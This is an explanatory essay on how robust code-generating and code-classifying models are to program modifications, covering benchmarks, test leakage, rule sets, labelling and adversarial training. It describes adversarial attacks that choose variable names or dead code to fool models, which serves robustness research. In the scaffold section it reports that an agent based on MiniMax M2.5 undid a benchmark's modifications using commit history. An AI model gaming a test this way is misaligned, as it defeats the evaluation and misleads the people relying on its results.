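In *ReCode*, an early attempt to find out, Wang, Li and colleagues (2022) asked models to write Python functions after applying more than 30 kinds of change to the task descriptions, function names and partly written code. They made five versions of each random change, and a model passed a task only if its code was correct for every version of every change in a category, such as syntax. CodeGen did better on this worst-case score than InCoder and GPT-J when all three had 6 billion parameters. After syntax changes on one of the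 two benchmarks, for example, the Python version of CodeGen passed 15.2% of the tasks and the other two each passed 7.9%.

Wang and colleagues list a diverse training corpus as a cause of this robustness, but in their text they call it only "possibly" the reason. The three models differ in more than their data, and no experiment varied only diversity. More training code in the language of the test may have mattered more than a wider range of languages. CodeGen has a version trained on several programming languages and another made by training that version further on Python. At 6 billion parameters, the Python version had the better worst-case score in all eight combinations of benchmark and category.

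Model size had a clearer effect. The average worst-case score rose from 17.4% for the Python version of CodeGen with 2 billion parameters to 21.7% for the one with 16 billion. But the share of tasks on which some change turned a right answer wrong, or a wrong one right, also rose, from 27.90% to 35.91%. Wang and colleagues warn that larger models may overfit, and that models "may learn to generalize in a non-robust way", for example by using accidental patterns in the data.

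A simpler explanation for the second increase is that a model that solves more tasks at first has more right answers to lose. Averaged over the eight combinations, the smaller model lost about 50% of its original score in the worst case, and the larger one lost about 51%. So the larger model passed more tasks after modification mainly because it solved more to begin with, and its successes were about as fragile as the smaller model's. The warning still applies to anyone who treats a higher worst-case score as proof that a model has stopped relying on accidental patterns.

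In tests of newer models, robustness doesn't improve steadily with size or general ability either. Spiess and colleagues also tested their 14 models on functions rewritten by swapping operands, exchanging the two branches of a condition, replacing one kind of loop with another, and inserting dead code. After these rewrites, Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy fell from 99.24% to 95.79%, while GPT-5.2's fell from the same score to 76.40%, about as low as after variables were renamed. GPT-5 Nano, which is smaller and older, fell only from 97.20% to 87.92%. Among the open models, Nemotron 14B dropped by almost 11 points, while a DeepSeek model with 1.5 billion parameters stayed at about 40%.

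Part of GPT-5.2's drop may come from test data that leaked into its training. The test functions and their answers had been public before the model's release, and a model that remembers the answers gets a score on the original programs that it can't match on modified ones. Spiess and colleagues did not test for leakage, but one of their other experiments gives a clue. They repeated the test in which only the inputs vary, this time with a prompt that also told the model to consider types and exceptions. GPT-5.2's accuracy was:

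| Prompt | Published inputs | New inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Usual prompt | 99.12% | 79.61% |
| Prompt mentioning types and exceptions | 76.17% | 75.98% |

The longer prompt lowered accuracy by 23 points on the published inputs but by less than 4 on the new ones. If it merely made the task harder, the two drops should have been about the same. The difference is what we would expect if the model had memorised the published answers and recalled them only when the question came in its usual form. Spiess and colleagues favour a different explanation for the contrast with GPT-5 Nano, which is that compression made the smaller model less prone to overfitting. If leakage is the main cause, though, GPT-5.2's real accuracy on such functions was about 80% all along, and renaming variables lowered it by perhaps 4 points instead of 23.

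Wu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, reviewed 149 papers on the security of code models and found that leakage between training and test data was a recurring weakness. They also note that gains on a popular Python benchmark often collapsed when researchers added tests for edge cases. One safeguard is to test on code that can't have been in the training data. Giagnorio and colleagues chose languages whose stable versions came out after the models' known training cut-off dates. Before they trained models on Gleam and MoonBit, they removed every file with a function that had the same name as one in their tests, and checked the rest for matching sequences of eight tokens.

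Isolating the effect of diversity would require training the same network several times on equal amounts of code, changing only how many language features and combinations the code contains, and then testing each version on modified programs that weren't in any of the training sets. Wang and colleagues left this experiment to future work. Companies could run it more easily than outside researchers, who usually can't see what a commercial model was trained on.

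Even a perfect measure of the corpus might not predict how robust a finished tool will be. Mahmud and colleagues tested four models, each in two scaffolds (software that lets a model search a repository, edit files and run commands). For each of 54 tasks, every combination of model and scaffold made 20 attempts on the original repository and one on each of 20 modified copies, for a total of 17,280 runs. The success rate was lower on the modified copies in 13 of the 16 combinations of model, scaffold and benchmark, and the drop was statistically significant in six.

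On the same 28 tasks, Qwen 3.6-27B lost 0.2 percentage points in one scaffold and 5.2 in the other. Its weights and training data were the same both times, so corpus coverage can't explain the difference. An agent can also succeed without coping with the modified code. In one run, an agent based on MiniMax M2.5 found the modifications in the repository's commit history and undid them before finishing its work.

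## What a set of program modifications can reach

A corpus of any practical size misses most combinations of rare features. Modification rules can build some of these combinations out of programs that the corpus already contains. To see which ones, let S be the set of seed programs and apply every rule wherever it fits:

```
R_0     =  S
R_(k+1) =  R_k  ∪  { r(p) : p is in R_k and rule r applies to p }
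```

R_k contains every program that takes at most k steps to make from a seed, and a program is reachable if it is in R_k for some k. Many rules need extra information, such as the new name in a renaming, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a rule as a function of a program and some parameters. In the notation above, each choice of new name counts as a separate r. One renaming rule and a list of 10,000 names give up to 10,000 new programs for every variable in the corpus, but each has the same structure as its seed.

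### The rules in the 2020 experiment

Bielik and Vechev used six families of rules. In the table, `e` is an expression in the program and `c` is an inserted one.

| Family | Example | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Renaming variables, fields and properties | `obj.x` → `obj.y` | Behaviour and types |
| Substituting constants | `"get"` → `"load"` | Types only |
| Adding parameters and arguments | `inc(x)` → `inc(x, c)` | Types only |
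| Wrapping in a conditional | `e` → `c ? e : e` | Behaviour and types |
| Wrapping in an array | `e` → `[e, e][0]` | Behaviour and types |
| Adding dead code | nothing → `c` or `{x: y, z: c}` | Behaviour and types |

An extra argument can change what a program does without changing its types. For example, `parseInt("10")` returns 10, while `parseInt("10", 2)` reads the text as a binary number and returns 2.

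The inserted expression `c` is either a copy of an existing expression or a random one built from constants and binary operators, such as `(8 - 3) * 2`, up to a depth of 3. This limits what the rules can reach, as a small seed program shows:

```
const counter = {
  n: 0,
  start() { return 1; },
  next() { return this.n + 1; }
};
```

Six steps, one from each family, turn it into this:

```
const counter = {
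  total: 7,
  start(x) { return [1, 1][0]; },
  next() {
    8 * 3;
    return (5 - 2) ? this.total + 1 : this.total + 1;
  }
};
```

The first call to `next` now returns 8 instead of 1, but the types are the same as before.

No sequence of these rules can put an arrow function into this program. Renaming and constant substitution do not change the program's structure. The other rules add only names, arrays, objects, conditionals and inserted expressions, and each inserted expression is either a copy of code that has no arrow functions or a combination of constants and operators. Applying one rule to a program without arrow functions therefore produces another program without them, and by induction the same is true after any number of steps.

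One more rule is enough to change this. Suppose it rewrites a method `m() { return e; }` as the arrow function `m: () => e`, provided that `e` doesn't mention `this`, `arguments` or `super`, which mean something different in an arrow function. The rule can't touch `next`, but it turns `start` into `start: () => 1`. The conditional rule can then copy `this.n` from `next` and use it as the condition:

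```
start: () => this.n ? 1 : 1
```

The program now has `this` inside an arrow function, which neither rule could have produced alone. That corner case made `prev` difficult in the earlier version of `counter`.

Adding one seed program would also work. If the new seed defines an object with the arrow function `zero: () => 0` and a method that reads `this.ms`, the original rules can reach `zero: () => this.ms ? 0 : 0`. The seed only needs to contain the parts from which the rules can assemble the corner case.

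Reaching a corner case does not necessarily teach a model how to handle it. In adversarial training, each sample keeps its original position and label. The `1` in `start` is still a number, so training on it teaches the model not to be misled by a nearby `this.n`. The copied `this.n` is new code and has no label, and reusing the label from `next` would be a mistake because `this` no longer refers to `counter`. To learn the type of `this.n` in an arrow function, the model needs a labelled sample at that position, which has to come from a seed or an oracle.

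### What makes a rule set more expressive

Bielik and Vechev call their list of modifications "far from exhaustive". New kinds of rule, longer sequences, and a richer grammar for the inserted code would each extend such a list.

*Semantic-Preserving Transformations as Mutation Operators* (Hort, Vidziunas and Moonen, 2025) found 94 different program modification rules in 28 publications. Most researchers use the same few. Variable renaming appears in 25 of the publications, while dozens of other rules appear in only one. *Metamorphic Testing of Deep Code Models* (2025), a literature review, warns that relying on a few dominant kinds of rule may narrow what researchers test.

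A new rule also extends reach only if the seed programs contain code that it matches. Hort and colleagues applied 16 rules to 2,732 C and C++ functions. Four rules applied to every function, but they only changed whitespace or comments, or added dead code. A rule for variable initialisation applied to 60% of the functions, and most of the others applied rarely, some only three times. *SCRBench* (2026), a test of reasoning about code changes, leaves out one category of rule because it altered only 3 of 418 programs.

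A rule may even match nothing. *Certificate-Carrying Transformation of Event-Driven Block Programs* (2026) includes a rule that removes an assignment to a variable if the program overwrites the value before reading it. Of the 300 projects in the test, 105 assigned to a variable twice, but the rule never applied because the code always read the variable before overwriting it.

Longer sequences help when one step makes another possible, as in the arrow function example. Otherwise they may add little. For instance, any result of renaming a variable twice can be reached by renaming it once. Longer sequences also take more computation to search, because there are so many of them. Eight rules, the number Ramakrishnan and colleagues used, give 32,768 sequences of five steps, even before choosing where to apply each rule and with what parameters.

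The grammar for inserted code can be large and still not very expressive. Suppose that there are 10 constants and 4 operators, and that a constant on its own has depth 1. The number of different expressions up to each depth is

```
depth 1:   10
depth 2:   10 + 4 · 10²   =      410
depth 3:   10 + 4 · 410²  =  672,410
```

None of the 672,410 expressions contains a variable, a call or a function. Allowing depth 4 would add about 1.8 trillion expressions, but none of those would contain them either. Adding arrow functions to the grammar would let the existing rules produce them, at least as dead code.

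The choice of inserted code can also affect test results. *Characterizing Robustness in Semantic Code Clone Detection* (2026) tests tools that decide whether two pieces of code do the same job. Different constructions from the same family of modifications revealed different errors, even when the locations and the number of edits matched. A paper that lists "dead code" among its modifications may therefore have tested many or few of the constructions in that family.

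### Knowing the right answer

A single rule that replaces any part of a program with anything the language's grammar allows could reach every program, and so cover every language feature and corner case. But it would be almost useless for training, because most of the results would need new labels and the search would have to find informative programs among an unlimited number of others. Ramakrishnan and colleagues prove that finding the worst modification is PSPACE-hard even with a fixed set of rules and a fixed sequence length, which means it is at least as hard as any problem a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory.

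More restricted rules avoid the labelling problem if they preserve the program's behaviour, but no algorithm can check this for every pair of programs. To see why, take any function `p` that has no visible effects and never raises an error, and compare:

```
function f() { p(); return 1; }
function g() { return 1; }
```

The two functions behave the same if `p` eventually stops, and differently if it runs forever. An algorithm that could always determine whether two programs are equivalent could therefore determine whether any such `p` stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for all programs.

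Proofs are still possible for many individual pairs. *IRONPROOF* (2026) describes a tool that translates COBOL programs into Python and tries to prove that the two versions are equivalent. Of 291 programs written by other people, it proved 153 equivalent to their translations, partly verified 66 and failed to process 72. Some of the proofs covered only one execution of a program, and without them the total falls to 116, or 40%. The tool proved equivalence for 92% of the 491 programs that the researchers had generated or written themselves. Anyone who trained only on modified programs with a complete proof might have to discard more than half of them, and probably the unusual ones most often.

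It is often easier to prove or argue that a rule is safe if it applies only where certain conditions are known to hold. In the block-program study, an optimiser suggests changes and a checker accepts only those that meet the conditions. The checker accepted at least one change in 283 of the 300 projects. When the researchers removed the conditions, it accepted changes that altered behaviour.

Mahmud and colleagues follow the same principle in Python. Their renaming rule excludes parameters, loop variables, variables passed as arguments, and variables that hold the result of a call. It wouldn't rename `hex` to `color`, because `hex` is a parameter, and in Python a caller can refer to a parameter by name. Strict conditions like these make errors less likely, but they also prevent the modifications from reaching many ordinary programs.

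Tests give weaker evidence than proofs. A reliable test that passes before a modification and fails afterwards shows that the behaviour has changed, but passing tests show only that it is the same on the inputs they try. When Mahmud and colleagues applied each of their 14 rules everywhere it fitted in three large Python projects, all of the roughly 43,000 tests had the same outcomes as before. They call this "evidence rather than proof" because the tests don't cover everything the code can do.

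Another option is to use a language model to judge whether the behaviour has changed. In *EquiBench* (2025), the model o3-mini correctly identified 90.5% of the non-equivalent pairs of graphics-card programs but only 27.5% of the equivalent ones. As a filter for such programs, it would have rejected most valid modifications and accepted almost one in ten invalid ones. Newer models are probably better, but some cases remain hard to settle. *Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) studies refactorings, which are changes meant to improve code without altering what it does. It leaves two cases open because the model reported a possible change in behaviour but gave too little evidence of one.

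When a modification changes the right answer, the rule that makes the modification can sometimes supply the new label. *LLMs are Brittle to Simple Code Transformations* (2025) describes a benchmark in which models judge whether two programs are equivalent. Each kind of modification has one version that preserves behaviour and another that deliberately breaks it, so the correct answer depends on which versions the researchers applied. A rule that turns a function into a generator could likewise change the type of each direct call to "iterator", but it would also have to find every variable that stores such a result and every function that returns one. That requires most of a type checker, so it is simpler to run the TypeScript compiler on the new program. Tasks without such a tool need another source of correct labels, such as a test suite or a person.

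### How often modifications go wrong

Hort and colleagues wanted to use program modification rules to improve tools that detect security flaws. They took 39 rules from four publications and checked the results of each by hand on up to 20 functions. Of the 39 rules, 23 changed the behaviour of at least one function. One rule moved the declaration of a loop variable into the first of two loops, which left the second loop using an undeclared variable. Another didn't account for assembly code inside C functions.

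The 59% is the share of rules with at least one fault, not the share of modified programs that were wrong. It may overstate the faults in the rules as originally published, since some of the rules came from other tasks and Hort and colleagues applied them to single functions instead of whole files. The 16 rules that passed may still have faults, since a rule that goes wrong on 14% of functions has about a 5% chance of passing a check of 20.

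*Towards Effective Black-Box Adversarial Attacks on Deep Code Models* (2026) gives error rates for modified programs. Its attack combines renaming with structural changes written by a language model, and automatic checks then look for signs that the behaviour has changed:

| Modification | Passed | Failed | Could not tell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renaming | 99.58% | 0.19% | 0.23% |
| Adding dead code | 98.72% | 0.61% | 0.67% |
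| Reordering statements | 97.91% | 0.96% | 1.13% |
| Replacing control structures | 92.64% | 1.83% | 5.53% |

The researchers also ran the modified C programs that they could, about 88% of the total. Of these, 98.4% to 98.8% kept the same verdict, meaning the same kind of failure for a program with a security flaw and the same output for a harmless one. Leaving out the programs whose verdict changed lowered the attack's success rate by only 1.1 to 1.5 percentage points, so invalid modifications explain very little of its success.

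Smaller manual checks give similar or better results. In *NatGVD* (2025), all the modified files compiled, and two of the researchers checked a random sample of 100 and found no change in behaviour. With a sample of that size, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

Zhu and colleagues inspected 63 modifications modelled on developers' commits and judged 58 of them fully equivalent. The other five changed how the code handles a missing value. For example, one function that crashed when given no compressor name now picks a default. Zhu and colleagues still count these five as valid because their test inputs are never empty. That is reasonable for their experiment, but if the task were to predict whether a function can crash, the same change would alter the right answer.

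Even tools that programmers use every day contain such errors. *Detecting Behavioral Changes in Python Refactoring Implementations with Foundation Models* (2026) lists more than ten behaviour-changing bugs in Rope, a refactoring library for Python. In one, Rope moved code into a new method but placed the method outside its class, so the program stopped with an error. The program used in the study contains 77% of Python's keywords but not `yield`, `global` or `finally`, so it could not reveal bugs involving those keywords. An audit of modification rules therefore has the same coverage problem as a training corpus.

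Small error rates matter more in adversarial training than they would if the modifications were chosen at random. Bielik and Vechev's search tried 20 modifications for each sample in training. If 1% of modified programs have a wrong label and the errors are independent, there is an 18% chance that at least one of the 20 is mislabeled. When the model gives the right answer for a mislabeled program, the loss is high, so the search is likely to select that program and the model will be trained to make a mistake. Testing is even more sensitive to wrong labels. With 1,300 modifications per sample, an error rate of just 0.1% would give 73% of samples at least one wrong label, and a perfect model would seem to fail on all of those samples.

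Real errors cluster in particular rules and programs, so fewer samples would be affected than this calculation implies. Type inference is also less sensitive to these errors than the tasks in most of these audits, because many changes in behaviour do not change the types. Where an oracle exists but is slow, it could check only the program the search selects, instead of every program the search tries.

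## Searching for the worst modification during training

Once someone has chosen the modification rules and a source of correct labels, adversarial training still has to find, for each training program, a modified version on which the current model does badly. In its simplest form, the training loop is:

```
for each batch of samples:
    new_batch = []
    for each (x, y) in the batch:
        worst = x
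        repeat 20 times:
            z = x after a random sequence of allowed modifications
            if loss(model(z), y) > loss(model(worst), y):
                worst = z
        add (worst, y) to new_batch
    adjust the model to lower its loss on new_batch
```

For the colour function, the search might try changing `16` to `8`, renaming `v` to `n`, and renaming `hex` to `color`. If the losses for the type of `hex.substring` are 0.11, 0.15 and 2.3, the loop keeps the third version, with the label "string". Training on it raises the probability of "string" for `color.substring`, so `color` may no longer be the worst name on the next pass through the corpus. The search therefore has to run on every pass.

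Scoring a candidate takes a forward pass, in which the network computes its answer. Adjusting the model also takes a backward pass, which computes how each weight affected the loss and takes roughly as much compute as two forward passes. Ordinary training therefore takes the equivalent of about three forward passes per sample. The loop above takes about 24, eight times as much, not counting the time needed to modify the programs.

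Researchers also use the term "adversarial training" more loosely. *Security of Language Models for Code* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2024) describes it as including adversarial examples in the training process. That would cover a procedure that needs less computation, in which researchers attack a finished model once and then train it further on the examples they found. The model may come to handle these examples easily during the further training, since they were only the worst ones for the original model.

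### Choosing the candidates

In their experiments, Bielik and Vechev used random sampling, drawing a modification rate from a normal distribution with mean 0.1 and standard deviation 0.4, then modifying each position in the program with that probability. Some candidates contain one or two changes and others contain many. Taken literally, this procedure would leave the program unmodified about 40% of the time, because the rate would be below zero. Random sampling works with any rule, but it tries positions that hardly affect the model's answer as often as those that determine it.

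Applying renamings and new constants once across the whole training set took 0.1 seconds, because the software can directly edit the arrays of numbers that the network reads. Structural changes took 7 seconds, because the software has to turn the arrays back into programs, modify those, and convert them again. With 20 candidates per sample, the modifications take 2 seconds or 140 seconds for each pass through the training set.

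Gradients can guide the search towards better candidates. A gradient measures how quickly the loss changes when each number in the network's input changes slightly, so positions with large gradients are good places to modify. Gradients can also help choose a new name. The search represents the word at a position as a list with one entry for each word in the vocabulary, set to 1 for the current word and 0 for all the others. One backward pass computes a gradient for every entry, and the word with the largest gradient value should raise the loss most. Trying every word in a 15,000-word vocabulary would take 15,000 forward passes.

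The estimate is rough because a gradient describes the effect of small changes, and replacing a word is a large change. It also works only for replacing one word with another, because no entry in the list stands for an edit such as "wrap this in a conditional".

Ramakrishnan and colleagues got around this by splitting the search in two. They first apply structural rules that leave a hole where a name should go, as in this piece of dead code:

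```
if (false) { int HOLE = 0; }
```

They call a program with holes a sketch, and they use the gradient to choose a word for each hole. They made all the sketches in advance to avoid converting programs back and forth during training.

| Search | Modifications it can choose | Main cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Any | One forward pass per candidate; no guidance |
| Gradient alone | Renamings and changed constants | One forward and one backward pass; rough estimate |
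| Sketches with gradient-filled holes | Sequences of structural changes and renamings | One search per sequence, and the number of sequences grows exponentially |

### An adversary that takes k steps

Ramakrishnan and colleagues define a k-adversary as a search that applies k modifications in a row, choosing the rules and names that maximize the loss. Three of their eight rules rename a local variable, a parameter or a field. The others add dead code, add a print statement, wrap the method in a block that catches errors, replace `true` or `false` with an equivalent comparison, and unroll one step of a loop. All except loop unrolling are parametric, meaning they leave a hole to fill. The print rule changes what the program displays, so it doesn't strictly preserve behaviour, but it leaves the right answer for their task unchanged.

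The task was to predict a method's name from its body. The score, F1, combines the share of predicted words that are correct with the share of the correct name's words that the model predicts. If the model answers `findTarget` and the right name is `indexOfTarget`, these shares are 1/2 and 1/3, and F1 is 0.4. In one example, a model correctly named a method `indexOfTarget` but changed its answer to `search` after print statements were added for logging.

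They trained two kinds of network on 150,000 methods from each of four datasets, two in Java and two in Python. Seq2seq is a recurrent network that reads the method as a sequence of word fragments, while code2seq reads paths through the syntax tree. Choosing names by gradient made the attack much stronger. On one Java dataset, wrapping the method in a try-catch block with a random variable name lowered the F1 of an ordinarily trained seq2seq by 2.5 points, while a name chosen by gradient lowered it by 9.4. For code2seq, renaming a parameter lowered F1 by 0.3 points when the new name was random and by 4.7 when it was chosen by gradient.

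With k = 1, the adversary has to try only eight sketches per program. With k = 5, there are 32,768 possible sequences of sketches, so Ramakrishnan and colleagues sampled ten per program. Making, filling and scoring those ten for each of 20,000 test programs took a little over three hours with code2seq, so trying every sequence would have taken more than a year. Sampling 50 sequences lowered the F1 of one adversarially trained model from 29.7 to 27.4, so the k = 5 scores below are probably a few points too high.

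Even training with k = 1 required shortcuts. The search chose new names only once per pass through the corpus, or once every two passes for code2seq, and it picked the rule with the highest loss over a whole batch instead of a separate rule for each program. The loss weighted the original programs at 0.4 and the modified ones at 0.6 to keep the model accurate on ordinary code.

The study compared this method with three others. Ordinary training used no modifications. Plain augmentation added one randomly modified copy of each program, without searching. "Worst rule, random name" searched over the rules but filled the holes at random. The table gives F1 averaged over the four datasets. Both attacks use gradients to choose names.

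| Training | seq2seq, unmodified | seq2seq, k = 1 | seq2seq, k = 5 | code2seq, unmodified | code2seq, k = 1 | code2seq, k = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 33.3 | 19.7 | 12.1 | 39.4 | 22.2 | 15.4 |
| Plain augmentation | 33.7 | 23.5 | 18.2 | 39.6 | 22.1 | 15.0 |
| Worst rule, random name | 39.1 | 30.2 | 25.1 | 40.0 | 25.2 | 19.9 |
| Worst rule, name by gradient | 39.1 | 33.5 | 29.7 | 40.4 | 28.1 | 23.8 |

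Training against one modification at a time gave substantial protection against attacks that apply five. But nobody trained a model with k = 5, so we can't tell how much more protection that would have given. The five-step attacks also combine the same eight rules used in training.

The last two rows differ only in how the search picked names, so comparing them most directly shows what a better search adds. For both networks, choosing names by gradient improved results by about 3 points against one modification and 4 to 5 points against five. The larger gap between plain augmentation and "worst rule, random name" is harder to interpret, because the second method also showed the model a wider variety of modified programs.

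Some of seq2seq's gain has little to do with robustness, because both kinds of adversarial training also raised its score on unmodified programs by about 6 points. We can correct for this by comparing the share of the score on unmodified programs that remains after one modification. That share rose from 59% to 86% for seq2seq and from 56% to 70% for code2seq. Ramakrishnan and colleagues suggest that code2seq benefits less because a single modification can alter several of the paths it takes as input.

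### Is the search worth it?

Plain augmentation takes much less compute than adversarial training because it never scores candidates. Measuring what the scoring adds requires comparing models trained on equal amounts of modified code from the same source. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2024) came close to this comparison in *GenCode*. On each pass through the corpus, they applied 23 kinds of edit to the training programs to produce a large pool of candidates. They then trained on a subset the size of the original corpus, selecting candidates by highest loss, by lowest loss, or at random.

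Two attacks, MHM and ALERT, searched for harmful variable names to use against the trained models. According to *Boosting Source Code Learning with Text-Oriented Data Augmentation* (2023), MHM picks new names by random sampling, while ALERT takes suggestions from a language model. The table shows how often the attacks succeeded (lower is better), averaged over both attacks and three small models (CodeBERT, GraphCodeBERT and CodeT5).

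| Training data | Identify the problem a program solves | Detect programs that do the same job |
|---|---|---|
| Original programs only | 40.2% | 14.0% |
| Modified, lowest loss | 42.7% | 23.1% |
| Modified, random choice | 34.1% | 10.0% |
| Modified, highest loss | 30.8% | 8.2% |

Random choice achieved about two-thirds of the improvement on both tasks, and selecting by loss added the rest. Dong and colleagues ranked the candidates over the whole dataset, so a difficult program could supply many of the selected samples and an easy one none. This differs slightly from adversarial training, but the result suggests that most of the benefit comes from seeing modified programs, and that choosing those with high loss brings a smaller, consistent gain.

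Picking the modified programs with the highest loss may also become less useful as training goes on. In a preliminary experiment, Dong and colleagues trained CodeBERT on 100 random selections of modified programs. Selections with a higher average loss tended to produce more accurate models, but the correlation weakened later in training. They suspect that the programs with a high loss at that stage are ones the model cannot learn.

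*Adversarial Attacks on Code Models with Discriminative Graph Patterns* (2023) offers some evidence that the search may be unnecessary. Inserting code patterns at random into about half the training samples, without consulting the model, worked about as well as retraining on examples found by the ALERT attack, and better than retraining on those found by CARROT. However, the tests used adversarial examples made for the original models. A new search against each retrained model would have been harder to withstand and might have changed how the methods ranked.

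Training on modified programs can also make a model less accurate on ordinary code. In *Assessing and Improving Syntactic Adversarial Robustness of Pre-trained Models for Code Translation*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) found this with models that translate between Java and Python. For each program, they selected the modified version with the greatest semantic distance from the original, without using the model's loss. Training on these versions made the models more robust but some of them less accurate. Adding a gradient-based form of adversarial training improved robustness without the loss of accuracy.

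### Models that write code

A model that writes code needs a different kind of training sample. If a modification renames the variable `i` to `b` in a half-finished loop, the correct completion has to use `b` as well. Applying the same renaming to the original completion produces the correct one. A typo in a comment leaves the correct completion unchanged, but these models learn by predicting every token in a program, so training on the modified text would teach them to write typos.

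*CodeFort* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) deals with this by leaving unnatural tokens, such as typos and dead code, out of the loss, so the model reads them but does not learn to produce them. It modifies a quarter of the training programs with up to two random changes each, and does not search for the worst changes. The full method also keeps the original program in the batch alongside its modified copy, penalises differences between the model's predictions on the parts the two share, and hides some variable and function names from the model.

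The tests used 1,138 Python problems and the same kinds of modification as the training. The score below is the worst-case pass rate over ten modified versions of each problem, averaged over four kinds of modification.

| CodeGen model | Further training on ordinary code | Plain augmentation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million parameters | 7.5% | 10.6% | 12.5% |
| 2 billion | 16.7% | 22.9% | 23.2% |
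| 6 billion | 20.2% | 28.1% | 29.6% |

Plain augmentation accounts for about 83% of the average gain over ordinary code.

Further training on ordinary code that it hadn't seen did almost nothing for the largest model's worst weakness, changes to the code's syntax, while plain augmentation with a few well-chosen rules helped a lot. The extra code raised the worst-case score for these changes, which include renaming variables, from 2.2% to only 2.6%, and augmentation raised it to 27.7%. The extra code helped more with changed comments, where the score rose from 12.8% to 20.2%, and changed formatting, where it rose from 25.5% to 35.8%. However, this code wasn't selected to cover rare features, and the test favoured augmentation by using familiar kinds of modification.

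Zhang and colleagues also tried contrastive learning, which trains a network to represent two versions of the same program similarly and different programs differently. On the smallest model, it raised the worst-case score only from 7.52% to 7.79%, and adding it to a stronger method changed the score from 11.48% to 11.51%. They attribute the small gains to the method's comparison of whole programs, whereas a model that writes code needs a good representation at every token. But a version that compared individual tokens lowered the score to 11.18%, so this can't be the full explanation.

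Contrastive learning has looked better for models that classify code. *ContraBERT* (2023) reports that it made such models significantly more robust. In *Revisiting Pre-trained Language Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2025), UniXcoder, which was trained this way, lost only 0.1% of its performance on average when researchers rewrote the code, a result the study attributes to contrastive learning. The benefit may depend on the type of modification. Yang, Zhou and colleagues found that contrastive learning protected translation models better against changed names than against rewritten loops and conditions.

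### Larger models

Dong and colleagues also tested two language models with 7 billion parameters, StarCoder2 and Qwen2.5-Coder. They measured accuracy after applying one random modification to each test program, but didn't run the naming attacks on these models. Training on the highest-loss candidates raised this accuracy by an average of 0.98 points for StarCoder2 and 0.84 for Qwen2.5-Coder, compared with about 3 points for the three small models.

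The method removed about 31% of CodeBERT's errors on modified programs but only about 14% of StarCoder2's, so larger models' lower initial error rates don't fully explain why they gain less from it. It also used the most resources of the training methods whose resource use the study compared. A selection method that uses gradients and favours variety did better than choosing the highest loss in 11 of 20 comparisons, but never by more than 0.3 points. For models of this size, these results give little reason to spend more resources on choosing among the same modifications.

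Larger models can still need protection, despite the smaller gains. *Reassessing Code Authorship Attribution in the Era of Language Models* (2025) tested models that identify who wrote a program, using modified programs written by GPT-4. UniXcoder (223 million parameters) and DeepSeek-Coder (1.3 billion) were fooled more often than four models with 125 million parameters each. UniXcoder had done well at finding security flaws, which suggests that a single task isn't enough to judge a model's robustness.

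*Adversarial Attack Classification and Robustness Testing for Large Language Models for Code* (2025) found that five of the six models it tested were less robust to changes to words, such as renamed variables, than to changes to statements, such as inserted dead code. This suggests that a limited search might focus on renamings, which are also the quickest changes to apply and the ones a search can choose directly using gradients.

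### What a stronger search can find

Suppose that a share q of the allowed modifications of a program makes the model give a wrong answer. The probability that n random candidates include at least one of them is

```
1 − (1 − q)^n

q = 10%,   n = 20:      88%
q = 0.2%,  n = 20:       4%
q = 0.2%,  n = 1,300:   93%
```

Random candidates are therefore good at finding common failures, and a guided search mostly adds rare ones. This fits the experiments, in which random modifications brought much of the benefit. It may also explain why adversarial training alone brought only modest gains in the 2020 type-inference experiment, which tried 20 candidates per sample in training and 1,300 in testing. A failure that affects 1 modification in 500 would usually be found in testing but missed in a single pass of training. Ramakrishnan and colleagues used the same kind of search in training and in their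 k = 1 test, so their models had more chance to learn from the kinds of failures they were tested on.

A better search algorithm gets closer to the true maximum in the adversarial loss, but even a perfect search finds the maximum only over Δ(x), the set of programs reachable from x. If programs with arrow functions are unreachable, two models that agree on every reachable program have exactly the same adversarial loss, even if one handles arrow functions correctly and the other gets them all wrong. Training on this loss therefore does not favor the first model. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) lists greedy and genetic algorithms among the possible searches, and notes that adversarial training strengthens a model against the types of attack used in training.

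A model may still handle arrow functions correctly if what it learned from other programs carries over. Otherwise, someone has to extend the seeds or the rules, or use the search to generate new programs and an oracle to label them, as researchers have done to find counterexamples for static analysers.

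## Counterexamples compared with a larger dataset

In *Learning a Static Analyzer from Data*, Bielik, Raychev and Vechev (2016) ran a test close to the choice in the 2020 remark. They trained one program analyser on a fairly small set of programs plus counterexamples, which are new programs found by searching for ones the current analyser gets wrong. They trained another on about 100 times as much data, made by modifying programs without any search.

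Neither analyser was a neural network. Each was a set of if-then rules that an expert can read. The main task was points-to analysis, which works out what objects a variable may refer to when a program runs. The smallest example has two lines:

```
var b = {};
a = b;
```

The first line creates an empty object, and after the second line `a` refers to that object too. At least two rules give this answer. The right one follows the assignment, so that `a` refers to whatever `b` refers to. The other takes the variable declared in the preceding statement, which here also happens to be `b`. Inserting one unnecessary line separates them:

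```
var b = {};
var c = 1;
a = b;
```

The second rule now wrongly gives `a` the value 1, so it no longer fits the training data once this program is added.

### The loop

Bielik and colleagues automated this process with two components, a synthesiser that writes rules and a search that tries to break them:

```
data = seed programs with correct answers
repeat:
    analyser = synthesise(data)
    found = search for programs on which the analyser is wrong
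    if found is empty: stop
    add found, with the correct answers, to data
```

The synthesiser builds a decision tree. It first searches for one short sequence of steps through the syntax tree, such as "go to the right-hand neighbour", that gives the correct answer for every example. If no sequence does, it takes the best one and searches for a yes-or-no condition that separates the examples this sequence gets right from those it gets wrong. It then repeats this on each group. If no condition helps, that branch returns "could be anything".

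An answer can therefore be exactly right, wrong, or too vague to be wrong. Bielik and colleagues call an exactly right answer precise and a wrong one unsound. Their method guarantees that the finished analyser gives no unsound answers on its training data.

Bielik and colleagues use a loop that removes a bad rule by finding a program that contradicts it. They argue that preferring simpler models, a common defence against overfitting, isn't enough for a static analyser, because corner cases need extra rules, which a preference for simplicity discourages. The loop keeps every counterexample it has found, whereas adversarial training replaces each sample with whatever version is currently worst.

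### Modifications that change the answer

The search used two kinds of modification. The first kind, which preserves the program's behaviour, consists of adding dead code, renaming variables or functions, and adding expressions without side effects. If such a modification changes the analyser's answer, at least one of the two answers must be wrong, so the search can detect an error without knowing the right answer.

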